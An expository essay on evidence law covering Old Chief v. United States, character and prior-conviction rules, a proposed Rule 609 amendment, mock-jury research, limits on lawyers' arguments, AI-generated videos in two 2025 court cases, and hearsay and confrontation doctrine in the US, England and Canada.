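In 1993, after a fight in which someone fired a gun, federal prosecutors charged Johnny Lynn Old Chief with assault, using a gun in a violent crime and possessing a gun as a convicted felon. To prove the possession charge, they had to show that he had an earlier conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. He had one, for an assault that caused serious injury. Old Chief did not want the jury to learn that a man on trial for assault had committed an assault before, so he offered to stipulate (formally concede) that he had a qualifying conviction. The prosecutor refused and gave the jury the court record, which named the victim and the crime. The jury convicted him on every count.

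By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have kept the record out. The majority rejected Old Chief's argument that the name of his crime became irrelevant once he conceded the point, because the record still tended to prove that he belonged to the class of people who may not own guns. His offer mattered instead when weighing the record's value as proof against its risk of unfair prejudice. If a judge weighed each item alone, a party could pick the most inflammatory proof available and fall back on a milder version only after losing the objection. A judge should therefore compare the item with the available substitutes, and discount its value if one of them proves the same thing with less risk.

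Suppose that without the record or an admission, the jury would have thought it 50 percent likely that Old Chief had a qualifying conviction. The record would have made them nearly certain. His admission would do the same, so adding the record would contribute almost nothing except the danger of unfair prejudice. The case is easy because the admission could fully replace the record. It didn't matter to the charge which qualifying felony he had committed, and the majority quoted another court's remark that the law covered everything from possessing short lobsters to aggravated murder.

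The majority refused to extend this reasoning to proof of the crime itself. A defendant can't normally keep out the prosecution's evidence by conceding what it would prove, because "a syllogism is not a story". Jurors who expect to see a gun may hold its absence against the prosecutor, and jurors who notice a gap may wonder what the lawyers are hiding. The majority added that concrete evidence gives jurors the will to convict when convicting is hard. It therefore objected to feelings about the old crime but accepted those that the crime on trial provokes.

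These are claims about how jurors think, and the Court offered little research for them. *Narrative Relevance, Imagined Juries, and a Supreme Court Inspired Agenda* (Lempert, 2001) examines the decision's assumptions about juries and the empirical questions they raise. The four dissenters did not think that naming the earlier crime prejudiced Old Chief "unfairly" at all, and they complained that the majority had upset long-standing precedent. The majority limited its holding to proof of felon status. In other cases, a defendant does not win an appeal merely by pointing to milder evidence the prosecutor could have used.

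Old Chief's trial also shows that a warning can be a poor substitute for exclusion. The judge told the jurors to use the conviction only in deciding whether to believe Old Chief as a witness, but he had not testified. Taken literally, the instruction also barred them from using the conviction to find that he was a felon, so a jury that obeyed it would have had to acquit him of the charge that depended on his being one. His own lawyers had apparently asked for an instruction of this kind and withdrawn the request too late. A better instruction might have worked, but the jury convicted him, so this one plainly didn't guide the verdict.

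### Character and past crimes

Lawmakers have ruled out one line of reasoning in advance instead of leaving judges to weigh it in each case. Rule 404 bars using a person's character, or earlier crimes and other acts that suggest it, to show how he acted. Lawyers call this propensity reasoning. Justice Robert Jackson gave the usual defence of the rule in a 1948 opinion that the majority quoted in Old Chief's case. He wrote that character is relevant, but that it is said to "weigh too much with the jury" and to deny a person with a bad record a fair chance to answer a particular charge.

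Rule 404 bars evidence of a person's past acts when it is used to show that he acted in character, but the same evidence may be admitted for another purpose, such as proving motive, knowledge, intent or identity. If a thief opened a safe with an unusual home-made tool, a prosecutor may show that the defendant used the same tool in an earlier theft. The jury then has a reason to connect him with this safe that does not depend on his being the sort of man who steals. The permitted use is often hard to separate from the banned one, and a juror who hears the evidence for its permitted purpose also learns what Rule 404 was meant to keep from him, so Rule 403 still applies.

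Judges can disagree about whether past acts are character evidence even when the acts were good, as a February 2026 decision shows. Mondaq's *Second Circuit OKs 'Good Acts' Evidence on Intent* describes the case of a Colombian police officer tried for conspiring to import cocaine. He said he had believed he was helping to arrange a seizure, and testified that a colleague had told him of earlier tips that led to seizures and rewards. The trial judge excluded evidence that the colleague really had given such tips, treating it as proof of good character. The appeal court vacated the conviction because the evidence made the officer's account of the conversation more believable, regardless of the colleague's character.

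Congress has also lifted the ban for some crimes. Rules 413 and 414, which it enacted in 1994, allow evidence of earlier sexual assaults or child molestation on any relevant matter, including propensity, when the defendant is charged with the same kind of crime.

Like Canadian law, Rule 609 lets a prosecutor use some of a testifying defendant's convictions to impeach him, which means to attack his credibility. The theory is that someone willing to commit a serious crime is also more willing to lie under oath. It has some force for fraud and much less for assault. The version of the rule in U.S. Reports' *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* automatically admits convictions for any crime of dishonesty or false statement. It admits other felony convictions against an ordinary witness unless Rule 403 excludes them, but against a criminal defendant only if their value in showing that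 he may be lying outweighs the prejudice to him.

If judges could score value and prejudice on a common scale, and "substantially" meant twice as great, the tests would apply as follows to an item with a value of 10.

| Evidence | Test | Prejudice at which the judge may or must exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant evidence in general (Rule 403) | Exclude if prejudice substantially outweighs value | Above 20 |
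| A testifying defendant's felony, under the present Rule 609 | Admit only if value outweighs prejudice | 10 or more |
| The same felony, under the proposed Rule 609 | Admit only if value substantially outweighs prejudice | Above 5 |
| Any witness's crime of dishonesty | Admit | None |

Judges have no such scale, and the two quantities are of different kinds. The table shows only the direction and rough size of the tilts that lawmakers built into the rules.

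### The attempt to tighten Rule 609

The third row of the table comes from a proposal that the federal judiciary has considered for more than two years. In 2024 the advisory committee of judges, lawyers and officials that drafts evidence rules rejected a plan to stop parties from impeaching any witness with convictions that don't involve dishonesty. Its members agreed to consider a milder change, which would add "substantially" to the test for defendants (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2024). A year later the committee's *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) recommended publishing the change, and the public could comment from August 15, 2025, to February 16, 2026 (Congress.wiki, *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, 2025).

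Judge Jesse Furman, the committee's chair, explains its reasons in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). Many courts, he writes, had misapplied the existing test by admitting convictions that resembled the crime charged or were otherwise inflammatory. A conviction for the same crime is especially dangerous because it invites propensity reasoning, and the resemblance adds no information about whether the defendant tells the truth. Appeal courts seldom correct these rulings. In *Luce v. United States* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a defendant can appeal against one only if he testifies. A defendant who stays silent because of the ruling therefore cannot challenge it on appeal.

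Fourteen of the fifteen comments strongly supported the change. The one critic wanted a different date in a separate provision, which gives convictions extra protection after ten years. NACDL (2026), an association of criminal defence lawyers, would have preferred a ban on impeaching defendants with convictions, because it does not think they reveal much about honesty. AAJ (2026), a trial lawyers' association, wanted the official note to say expressly that the stricter test protects defendants. The committee approved the amendment by seven votes to two in May 2026, with the Justice Department in favour. In June the committee above it agreed unanimously and asked the Judicial Conference, the policy-making body of the federal courts, to send the amendment to the Supreme Court (Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure, *Summary of the Report of the Judicial Conference Committee on Rules*,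 2026).

Bantz (2026) reported on October 20, in *New Rule On Invoking Defendant's Past Convictions Hits Snag*, that the Conference's executive committee had recently intervened in the proposal and that the Justice Department had abruptly withdrawn its support. The proposal could still go forward. The same executive committee had objected to part of a rule on outside parties' briefs after the Conference sent it to the Supreme Court. According to the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure, the drafters withdrew that package in March 2026, cut the disputed provision and brought the rest back within months. The committee that reviews all such proposals next meets on January 5, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*. The Supreme Court must send an amendment to Congress by May 1 for it to take effect that December, so December 2027 is the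 earliest the proposal could do so.

Even if the amendment survives, it may not do much. The committee complains that judges misapply a test that already favours exclusion, and a judge who misreads "outweighs" may also misread "substantially outweighs". The obstacle to appeals would also remain. But the new wording would give defence lawyers something new to cite and show judges that the drafters think courts have been too generous to prosecutors.

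### What happens when jurors learn of a record

*Taking a Stand on Taking the Stand* (2009), by Theodore Eisenberg and Valerie Hans, used data from more than 300 real criminal trials in four large American counties. Sixty percent of defendants without a criminal record testified, against 45 percent of those with one. When defendants with records testified, juries learned of the record in about half the cases, and they rarely learned of it otherwise. So juries learned of the records of somewhat under a quarter of the defendants who had them.

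In most cases, knowing about the record made no clear difference to the verdict. But when the other evidence was weak, juries that knew of a record convicted more often. Eisenberg and Hans concluded that jurors sometimes rely on a record to convict when the rest of the evidence would not normally support it. The record could have produced this pattern by inflating jurors' estimates of guilt or by lowering the standard of proof they applied, and the study can't separate the two. Defendants also chose whether to testify, and judges chose which convictions to admit, so the trials in which juries heard about a record may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. The group of weak cases, on which the finding depends, was also small.

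Larry Laudan and Ronald Allen argued in *The Devastating Impact of Prior Crimes Evidence and Other Myths of the Criminal Justice Process* (2011) that the harm of prior crimes evidence is much smaller than lawyers believe. Defendants with records are convicted more often, but part of the difference appears even when nobody tells the jury about the record, so telling the jury cannot explain all of it. Jurors who hear nothing about a defendant's past may also guess that he has a record, because a defendant with a clean past has every reason to mention it.

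To see how strong that inference could be, suppose half of all defendants have records, and 60 percent of those without one let the jury know. Of every 100 defendants, the jury then hears nothing about the records of 70, of whom 50 have a record and 20 don't. A juror who hears nothing should think it about 71 percent likely that the defendant has a record. Exclusion then only partly protects people with records, and it harms the 20 whose clean past never came up.

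Still, guessing that a man has some record is very different from learning that he has committed this same crime twice. The argument also concerns defendants in general, while Eisenberg and Hans found their effect in weak cases, where a wrongful conviction is most likely, so both findings could be true. The sceptics' strongest point is that exclusion also does harm. Jeffrey Bellin's *The Silence Penalty*, a 2018 experiment, found that mock jurors convicted more readily both when the defendant testified and they learned of his record, and when he didn't testify at all. Defendants with records therefore face a disadvantage either way, and Rule 609 creates at least one of the two.

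### Gruesome photographs

Photographs of a victim's body are the standard example of inflammatory evidence, and they are easier to study because an experimenter can show them to some mock jurors and not to others. In a 1997 study of a mock murder trial by Kevin Douglas and colleagues, jurors who saw the photographs convicted about twice as often as those who did not, yet generally believed that the photographs had not affected them. If that is typical, asking jurors whether they can be fair will not identify those whom such photographs would influence.

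In 2006, David Bright and Jane Goodman-Delahunty compared how mock jurors responded to gruesome photographs, neutral photographs and no photographs. Jurors who saw gruesome photographs reported more anger at the defendant, and that anger helped explain why they gave the prosecution's evidence more weight. But neutral photographs also raised the conviction rate. Some of the effect may therefore come from having photographs at all, in which case a judge who replaced a gruesome photograph with a neutral one might remove only part of it.

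In 2018 Rebecca Grady and colleagues pooled the results of the available experiments in a meta-analysis. Gruesome photographs made emotional reactions stronger and legal judgments harsher, but the average effect on judgments was small. Dramatic results from single experiments, such as a doubled conviction rate, are therefore a poor guide to the typical case. A small average effect can still matter when jurors are close to undecided. Most mock jurors read or watch a short summary without the days of other testimony that might weaken a photograph's effect, and they know that nobody will go to prison.

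None of these experiments can show what the right reaction would have been. A photograph that shows how many times someone struck the victim may properly affect whether jurors think the killing was deliberate. The case for excluding a photograph is strongest when the parties agree about the injuries and dispute only who caused them, because the photograph then does little to help jurors decide who did.

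### England's looser rules

While American drafters were debating how to protect defendants from their records, England had already made such records easier to admit. The Criminal Justice Act 2003 abolished the common-law rules on bad character and replaced them with seven "gateways" for admitting such evidence. One gateway covers evidence relevant to an important matter in issue between the prosecution and the defendant. Under the act, such matters include whether the defendant has a propensity to commit crimes of the kind charged. The judge must refuse evidence under that gateway if the defendant objects and admitting it would make the trial too unfair. A London jury might well hear about the burglar's two convictions, which a Canadian jury would probably never learn about.

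The Court of Appeal soon set limits in *R v Hanson* (2005). It told judges to ask whether the convictions show a propensity, whether that propensity makes it more likely that the defendant committed this crime, and whether relying on the convictions would be just. It warned that prosecutors must not use bad character "simply to bolster a weak case", and that judges should tell juries not to convict wholly or mainly because of it. These limits are a sensible response to the danger that Eisenberg and Hans later found in American data. Under *Hanson*, judges should also consider whether the rest of the case is weak, which Rule 403 leaves to their general discretion.

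Before the reform, in a study published in 2000, Sally Lloyd-Bostock tested how English jurors might use such evidence. She showed mock jurors a condensed trial on video and varied what they learned about the defendant's past. Jurors who heard about a recent conviction for a similar crime thought him more likely to be guilty. Those who heard about a recent conviction for a different kind of crime did not, and if anything thought him less likely to be guilty than jurors who heard nothing about his record. This fits the idea that jurors assume some record when nobody mentions one. The results also suggest that the more relevant conviction is the more prejudicial one, since similarity gives a past crime both its probative value and most of its power to prejudice.

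No study has shown whether the act made verdicts more accurate. A 2009 evaluation by the consultants Morgan Harris Burrows, published by the Ministry of Justice, examined how courts and lawyers were using the new provisions, but the consultants had no independent record of who was guilty. English law also makes it a crime to ask jurors what they said while deliberating. Comparing conviction rates before and after the change would not settle the question, because defendants who expect the jury to hear about their past may plead guilty, changing the mix of cases that reach trial.

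### Limits on what lawyers may argue

Jurors also hear opening statements and closing arguments, which are not evidence but come from lawyers, whose job is to persuade. Courts give lawyers wide latitude to tell a story, express outrage and ask for a particular verdict, provided that they argue from the evidence. Some tactics are still prohibited.

In a "golden rule" argument, a lawyer asks jurors to put themselves in the victim's place. An injured man's lawyer may describe the pain in detail, but may not ask the jurors how much money they would want for the same injury. Courts object because a juror who imagines the injury as his own is deciding as an interested party. American courts reject the argument almost everywhere when it concerns the amount of damages, though some have allowed it on the question of who was at fault.

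Lawyers also may not vouch for a witness by telling the jury that they personally believe him. In *United States v. Young* (1985), the Supreme Court warned that when a prosecutor vouches, jurors may suppose that he knows of further evidence they haven't heard, and may trust the government's judgment over their own. The American Bar Association's ethics rules extend the ban to lawyers on every side. A lawyer may still argue that a witness is truthful because three others confirmed his account, since the jurors can check that reasoning for themselves.

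Enforcement is much weaker than the rules suggest. The opposing lawyer must usually object at once, which draws attention to the remark. The judge then tells the jury to disregard it, which people find hard to do. Appeal courts rarely reverse a verdict over such remarks. In *Darden v. Wainwright* (1986), the Supreme Court condemned a closing argument in which the prosecutor had called the defendant an animal, but let the conviction and death sentence stand because the remarks had not made the whole trial unfair.

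The "reptile" method shows how lawyers adapt to such limits. David Ball, a trial consultant, and Don Keenan, a lawyer, set it out in a 2009 manual for lawyers who represent injured plaintiffs. They claimed that jurors have a primitive part of the brain that takes over when it senses a threat to survival, and that a lawyer can awaken it by making the case about community safety. In a lawsuit over a truck accident, the lawyer first gets the company's witnesses to agree that a driver must never needlessly endanger the public. He then shows that the driver broke this rule and argues that a large award will make the roads safer for everyone, without ever asking the jurors to imagine themselves in the crash.

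Defence lawyers call this a golden rule argument in disguise. They also say it replaces the legal test of whether the driver took reasonable care with a stricter one that forbids any avoidable risk. Plaintiffs' lawyers answer that a jury's job is to apply the community's standards, and that negligence law is about safety. Judges disagree, and many refuse to ban the whole method because it is unclear which questions or statements a request to exclude "reptile tactics" covers. They prefer to rule on each one as it comes up. This seems right, since a ban on a style of persuasion would be hard to apply to a lawyer who asks ordinary questions in a calculated order.

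The manual's theory comes from the neuroscientist Paul MacLean, who thought that the human brain kept a reptilian core beneath layers that evolved later. Neuroscientists have largely abandoned that model. The method could still work, because fear can affect judgment even if MacLean was wrong about the anatomy. But its promoters' main evidence is a running total of the money won by lawyers who used it, with no comparison to what the same lawyers would have won without the method.

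### An avatar in New York and a dead man's voice in Arizona

On March 26, 2025, Jerome Dewald represented himself in an employment dispute before five judges of a New York appeal court. He had permission to play a recorded video of his argument. The video showed a younger man addressing the court. According to the Associated Press, one of the judges, Sallie Manzanet-Daniels, soon interrupted to ask whether the man was Dewald's lawyer. Dewald replied that he had generated the man with AI. She had the video switched off, told Dewald that she did not appreciate being misled, and let him continue in person. He later apologised, explaining that he had hoped the avatar would speak more fluently than he does.

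The judges objected that Dewald hadn't told them what he was going to show. They did not find that the avatar had said anything false or inflammatory, and its words were Dewald's own argument. The incident is therefore poor evidence that courts will refuse AI advocates for being too persuasive. A judge who had known in advance might still have refused, since a confident stranger's appearance could make an argument more persuasive without making it better, but the court did not have to decide that.

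An Arizona court heard a more emotional presentation a few weeks later. Gabriel Horcasitas had shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing on May 1, 2025, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of Pelkey, with a synthetic version of his voice, addressed Horcasitas. The video disclosed at the start that AI had produced it. The likeness then said that in another life the two men could probably have been friends, and that Pelkey believed in forgiveness. His sister, Stacey Wales, had written the words, based on what she thought he would have said.

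Judge Todd Lang told the family that he loved the video and had heard the forgiveness in it. He sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, the maximum for the crime and a year more than the prosecutors had requested. The video's message was one of mercy, but the family had asked for the maximum, and its other members spoke in their own voices. Nobody can tell from one case which of these, if any, led the judge to exceed the prosecutors' request.

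The evidence rules mostly do not apply at sentencing, when there is no jury to protect and victims' families have a right to be heard. If a prosecutor had offered the same video at trial to prove what Pelkey thought or how he died, the defense would have had strong objections. None of it was his testimony, a transcript of his sister's views would have given jurors the same information, and watching the dead man appear to speak might have made it hard for them to consider his killer's account fairly. A judge who compared the video with this substitute, as the majority in Old Chief's case required, would have had little trouble choosing the transcript.

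## Hearsay: statements whose source cannot be questioned

No lawyer could cross-examine the dead man whose likeness spoke in the Arizona courtroom. Courts have the same objection to a much more common kind of evidence, a witness repeating what someone else said. The hearsay rule excludes many such reports, although people rely on them constantly in daily life and are mostly right to.

### What counts as hearsay

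Suppose Ann tells her hairdresser that she saw Tom climb out of a window on the night of a burglary. At Tom's trial, the prosecutor calls the hairdresser to repeat the remark as proof that Tom was in the house. That is hearsay. Later Tom sues Ann for slander, and his lawyer calls the hairdresser to repeat the same words. They aren't hearsay now, because Tom is trying to prove that Ann made the accusation, not that it was true. The hairdresser heard Ann make it, so Ann's lawyer can question someone who knows whether she did.

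Lawyers call the person who made the original statement, here Ann, the declarant. The federal rules cover spoken and written statements, and gestures such as a nod if the person meant to assert something. A declarant must be a person. The federal drafting committee thought the hearsay rule probably did not apply to the output of AI systems. Furman explained in 2025 that the solution to hearsay is cross-examination, and no one can cross-examine a machine.

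Whether a statement is hearsay depends on why a lawyer offers it, so lawyers have a reason to find a permitted purpose. A prosecutor may ask a detective why he went to Tom's flat, and the detective may answer that Ann had named Tom. The prosecutor can claim that the answer only explains the visit, but many jurors will take it as evidence that Tom did it. If nobody disputes why the detective went there, the judge has a good reason to exclude the answer under Rule 403.

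### How a second-hand report can go wrong

If Tom did not climb out of that window, Ann's story could be false for any of four reasons. She may have misperceived the event, perhaps because it was dark. She may have seen it clearly but misremembered it by the time she had her hair cut. She may have lied because she and Tom had quarrelled. Or she may have worded it badly, so that the hairdresser mistook her guess for something she had seen or thought of the wrong Tom. Evidence scholars usually list these as the four dangers of hearsay: perception, memory, sincerity and wording.

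If Ann testifies, the court can test her story in three ways. She speaks under oath and can be punished for perjury, which mainly discourages lying. She must accuse Tom to his face, which some liars find hard, and the jurors can watch her. Cross-examination can address all four dangers. Tom's lawyer can ask how far away she stood, when she first told anyone, what the quarrel was about, and whether she saw Tom come out or only saw him near the window.

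The hairdresser is also under oath and in the room, but she can answer only for what she heard. If the lawyer asks whether the street lamp was working, she won't know. Rule 806 lets him attack Ann's credibility much as he could have if she had testified, so he can still prove the quarrel, but he can't discover a weakness by questioning Ann.

John Henry Wigmore, whose treatise dominated American evidence law for much of the twentieth century, called cross-examination the greatest legal engine ever invented for discovering the truth. It probably works better against some of the dangers than others. Jurors can often check answers about distance, light and dates against other evidence, but lies are harder to catch. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled about 200 studies in which people judged whether someone was lying, and found they were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50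 percent for guessing. Few of those studies had a skilled questioner or much at stake, so jurors may do better. Still, cross-examination may test sincerity least well, and courts have often justified exceptions to the hearsay rule by arguing that the declarant was probably sincere.

### Twenty-nine exceptions

Rule 803 lists 23 exceptions that apply whether or not the declarant could testify. Rule 804 adds five for declarants who can't. Rule 807 lets a judge admit other hearsay that seems trustworthy enough and is better evidence on the point than anything else the party could reasonably obtain. The rules also define eight kinds of statement as not hearsay, the most important being the opposing party's own statements. If Tom told the hairdresser that he did it, she may repeat it, because Tom was the speaker and can't reasonably object that he had no chance to question the speaker.

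Courts usually defend an exception by arguing that the circumstances reduce one or two of the dangers.

| Exception | Why courts trust the statement | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken in the excitement of a startling event | The speaker has had no time to invent a lie | Shock may have distorted what she saw |
| Words spoken while watching an event | Memory plays almost no part | She may have seen it badly or described it carelessly |
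| A dying person's account of what is killing him | People fear dying with a lie on their lips | He may not have seen his attacker, or may want revenge |
| A statement that damages the speaker's own interests | People rarely say such things unless they believe them | He may have misremembered |
| A routine business record | Firms depend on accurate records | The clerk may have been careless, or the firm may have had something to hide |

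So if Ann had run into the street screaming that Tom was climbing out of the window, the hairdresser could probably have repeated it to the jury.

The reasoning behind the exceptions to the hearsay rule gives critics a good argument against it. Courts admit an excited cry because the speaker is probably sincere, and a running commentary because the speaker's memory is fresh, so they seem to think that no single danger of hearsay is very serious. It is then hard to see why they exclude ordinary hearsay. A defender could consistently reply that the reasons for excluding hearsay only slightly outweigh the reasons for admitting it, so removing any one danger is enough to change the result. But this implies that most hearsay rulings are close calls that don't deserve the effort lawyers spend on them.

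The exceptions also depend on how reliable a statement is, whereas the fear that jurors overvalue hearsay concerns how reliable they will think it is. A drunkard's rumour does little harm if every juror recognises that it is unreliable, but a calm, detailed and mistaken account is more likely to mislead them, and it may still fit an exception.

Courts also justify admitting some hearsay by necessity, most clearly with dying declarations, because the speaker has died and cannot testify instead. But a party needs hearsay most when it has little other evidence, which is also when jurors' mistakes about the hearsay are most likely to decide the case.

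### The right to confront witnesses

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives a person accused of a crime the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him", a separate protection that is easy to confuse with the hearsay rule. The standard example of the abuse it was meant to prevent is the treason trial of Sir Walter Raleigh in 1603. The main evidence was a statement by his supposed accomplice, Lord Cobham, whom officials had questioned in private. Raleigh expected Cobham to retract the statement and asked the judges to bring him into court. The judges refused, and the jury convicted Raleigh.

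Michael Crawford, the defendant in *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), had stabbed a man who he believed had tried to rape his wife, Sylvia, and he claimed self-defence. Sylvia didn't testify, because state law generally barred one spouse from testifying without the other's consent. The prosecutor instead played her recorded police interview, which cast doubt on whether the man had been holding a weapon. The trial judge admitted the recording because it seemed trustworthy, which was the test under the Supreme Court's precedents.

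The Supreme Court overturned the conviction and discarded that test. A prosecutor may use an absent witness's "testimonial" statement to prove the truth of what she said only if she is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine her. A judge's view that the statement is reliable makes no difference. Justice Antonin Scalia compared the old approach to doing without a jury because the defendant is obviously guilty.

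The Court left the definition of "testimonial" largely to later cases, which have depended mostly on whether a statement's main purpose was to create evidence for a prosecution. In *Davis v. Washington* (2006), the Court allowed a woman's emergency call naming her attacker because she was asking for help. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), it rejected a laboratory's sworn certificates that a substance was cocaine when the analysts had not testified.

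The two protections therefore overlap only in part. If Ann names Tom to a detective in a formal interview, the Constitution ordinarily keeps her statement out of his trial unless he has had a chance to question her, even if the statement fits a hearsay exception. Her chat with the hairdresser isn't testimonial, so only the hearsay rule applies to it. The right of confrontation doesn't apply in civil cases, and a prosecutor can't invoke it.

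The right of confrontation can make it impossible to convict when a frightened victim refuses to testify. The Court has recognised that a defendant may forfeit the right by keeping a witness away, but in *Giles v. California* (2008) it held that he does so only if he meant to stop the witness from testifying. A man who kills his partner with no thought of a trial can therefore still object to the use of what she told the police.

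### Three reasons for keeping hearsay out

The usual explanation for excluding hearsay is that jurors believe it more than they should. This justifies a rule about hearsay in particular only if jurors would badly overvalue Ann's words when the hairdresser repeats them, but not when Ann testifies herself. If they would overvalue her live testimony too, her absence isn't the cause of the error.

This explanation fits best when the declarant can't testify. If Ann can testify, the jury can hear from her whether or not the judge admits the hairdresser's testimony. The prosecutor can call her if the judge excludes it, and Tom's lawyer can call and question her if the judge admits it. If Ann is dead and the judge excludes the hairdresser's testimony, the jury never hears Ann's account.

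Dale Nance's explanation, that the rules push each side to produce its best evidence, fits cases in which the declarant could testify. Suppose that, of 100 neighbours who identified a burglar correctly, 80 would stand up well to cross-examination, and that of 100 who were mistaken, 30 would. A prosecutor who can choose calls the neighbours who will do well and has hairdressers repeat what the others told them. The hearsay then comes from 20 neighbours who were right and 70 who were wrong, so it is correct only 22 percent of the time. A juror who doesn't think about why the neighbour is missing might put the figure at 50 percent. Under a rule against hearsay, the prosecutor must either call the neighbours who would do badly, and let the jury see their doubts, or do without their accounts.

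If jurors work this out themselves, the prosecutor gains nothing by sending the hairdresser and the rule isn't needed. Tom's lawyer could also call Ann, but he would have to find her and risk her repeating the accusation convincingly. It seems fairer to put that burden on the side that wants to use her words. But Nance's principle only partly explains the existing rule. Many exceptions admit a statement even when the declarant is available, and the rule sometimes excludes the words of dead people, even though no incentive could bring them to court.

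His principle is closer to Bentham's. According to Ehrenberg (2015), in *Less Evidence, Better Knowledge*, Bentham called hearsay "makeshift" evidence and would have excluded it as a general rule, but would have admitted it whenever examining the declarant was impossible or would cause too much delay, vexation or expense. He thought a mistake due to missing information was worse than one due to imperfect information, which a retrial could correct if the mistake came to light.

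Ehrenberg rejects the assumption, shared by Bentham and many of his critics, that a jury of ideal reasoners should hear everything. He relies on epistemic contextualism, the theory that how much justification a belief needs to count as knowledge depends on the setting. For example, a man may know from a friend's remark that the chemist closes at six. If his child's life depended on getting medicine that evening, the remark would no longer be enough, and he would ring the chemist.

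Jurors assess hearsay with the same skills they use on a friend's remark. Ehrenberg argues that such evidence makes a trial more like everyday life, where the standard for knowing something is lower. Two defendants facing the same charge might then be judged by different standards, depending on how much hearsay was admitted against each. Excluding hearsay, even when it is reliable, helps keep the standard high and uniform. He suggests that the argument could also apply to rules that let parties use copies in place of original documents. He also thinks the wide discretion of modern judges makes uniformity harder.

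Ehrenberg says that his argument concerns objective standards of knowledge and doesn't depend on how well jurors handle evidence, so experiments on jurors can't refute it. But Tom is worse off only if the people judging him become easier to satisfy, and that depends on how people actually behave. If they demand the same degree of certainty whatever they hear, it is hard to see what injustice he has suffered. The reasoner in Good's theorem would give the hairdresser's story the little weight it deserved and still require the same degree of certainty. The argument is more convincing as a guess that casual evidence makes real jurors content with casual proof, which researchers could test.

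### Do jurors discount hearsay?

Several mock-jury experiments have tested the claim that jurors overvalue hearsay. In 1991 Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos varied the strength of a criminal case and whether jurors heard hearsay. The strength of the case affected verdicts, but the hearsay had no clear effect.

In a 1992 study by Peter Miene, Roger Park and Eugene Borgida, mock jurors watched a videotaped trial. Some heard from an eyewitness, and others heard someone repeat an eyewitness's account. The eyewitness was much more persuasive than the second-hand account, which added little to the circumstantial evidence.

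Margaret Kovera, Park and Steven Penrod used a better design in the same year, because they knew what had actually happened. Some participants saw an event and others only heard about it from someone who had seen it. Mock jurors then rated testimony from both groups. The jurors were more sceptical of the second-hand witnesses, and their ratings matched those witnesses' actual accuracy more closely than they matched the eyewitnesses' accuracy. If this result holds generally, jurors may need more protection from confident eyewitnesses, whose testimony courts readily admit, than from hearsay.

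Justin Sevier's *Omission Suspicion* (2012) tested the inference on which Nance's argument depends. Mock jurors considered why a lawyer had offered hearsay instead of calling the original speaker, and they held it against a lawyer who seemed to have done so for tactical reasons. That weakens the case for a strict rule. But Ehrenberg notes that Sevier thinks evidence of jurors' competence doesn't defeat the philosophical arguments for exclusion.

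These studies show that jurors discount hearsay, but not whether they discount it enough. Suppose Ann's live testimony would have a likelihood ratio of 10, but the hairdresser's report of it deserves only 3. Jurors who give the report a ratio of 5 have halved the ratio and still overvalue it. If they need to be 90 percent sure to convict, the error changes the verdict only when the other evidence makes guilt between about 64 and 75 percent likely. An experiment with one invented case could easily miss that range, and a finding of no clear effect might mean only that the sample was too small. But an error this modest is a weak reason to exclude every second-hand report.

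### England and Canada

England abandoned the rule in civil cases. Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, a court may not exclude evidence on the ground that it is hearsay. A party should warn the other side before offering it, and the other side may ask the court's permission to cross-examine the declarant. The act's considerations for weighing hearsay include whether the party could reasonably have produced the declarant, how soon after the events she spoke, whether she had a motive to mislead and whether the story passed through several people. The first preserves much of Nance's incentive, because the judge may give hearsay less weight if the party could have called the declarant and did not.

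Judges sit alone in nearly all English civil cases, so the reform can't show how jurors would handle hearsay. Parliament was more cautious about criminal trials. The Criminal Justice Act 2003 still excludes hearsay unless it fits a listed category, the parties agree, or the judge finds that admitting it is in the interests of justice.

Canadian courts loosened the rule for jury trials as well. In *R. v. Khan* (1990), the Supreme Court of Canada accepted a mother's report of what her young daughter had told her about a sexual assault by a doctor. The trial judge had not allowed the child to testify. The case led to what Canadians call the principled approach, under which a judge may admit hearsay that fits no traditional exception if it is necessary and reliable enough. Ehrenberg sees this approach as the high point of Bentham's influence on judges.

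*R. v. Khelawon* (2006) shows that the approach can still be strict. An 81-year-old resident of a retirement home told an employee, and then the police, that the manager had beaten and threatened him. The police recorded his statement on video but did not put him under oath, and he died before the trial. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the statement was inadmissible. The man was frail, his mental capacity was in doubt, his injuries might have come from a fall, and the employee had a grievance against the home, but no one could question him about any of this.

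Under the judgment, hearsay can be reliable enough to admit if the circumstances leave little reason to doubt the statement, or if the fact-finder has some other adequate means of testing it, such as a video and an earlier cross-examination. The judge decides only whether the statement meets this threshold, and the fact-finder decides its final weight. The court added that a judge may ask whether a party made reasonable efforts to secure the declarant's evidence in a way that protected the other side. A prosecutor with an elderly witness therefore has a reason to arrange for cross-examination while the witness is alive.

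This test is more sensible than a list of exceptions because it addresses the dangers directly. It is also less predictable, and two judges may disagree about the same statement. The Canadian court tightened one part of it in *R. v. Bradshaw* (2017), after trial judges had relied heavily on other evidence that seemed to confirm a statement. Such evidence now counts towards admission only if it shows that the only likely explanation for the statement is that the declarant was truthful.

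### When the speaker is in court

American rule-makers have been more willing to relax the hearsay rule when the person who made the statement also testifies. Suppose Ben told the police that Tom had a gun, but testifies at Tom's trial that he saw no gun. Rule 801(d)(1)(A) has traditionally let the jury treat Ben's earlier statement as proof of the gun only if he made it under oath at a trial, deposition or similar proceeding. Otherwise, if a party asks, the judge must tell the jurors that they may use the statement to doubt Ben's testimony but not to conclude that Tom had a gun. The instruction is hard to follow because the obvious reason to doubt the testimony is that the earlier statement may be true.

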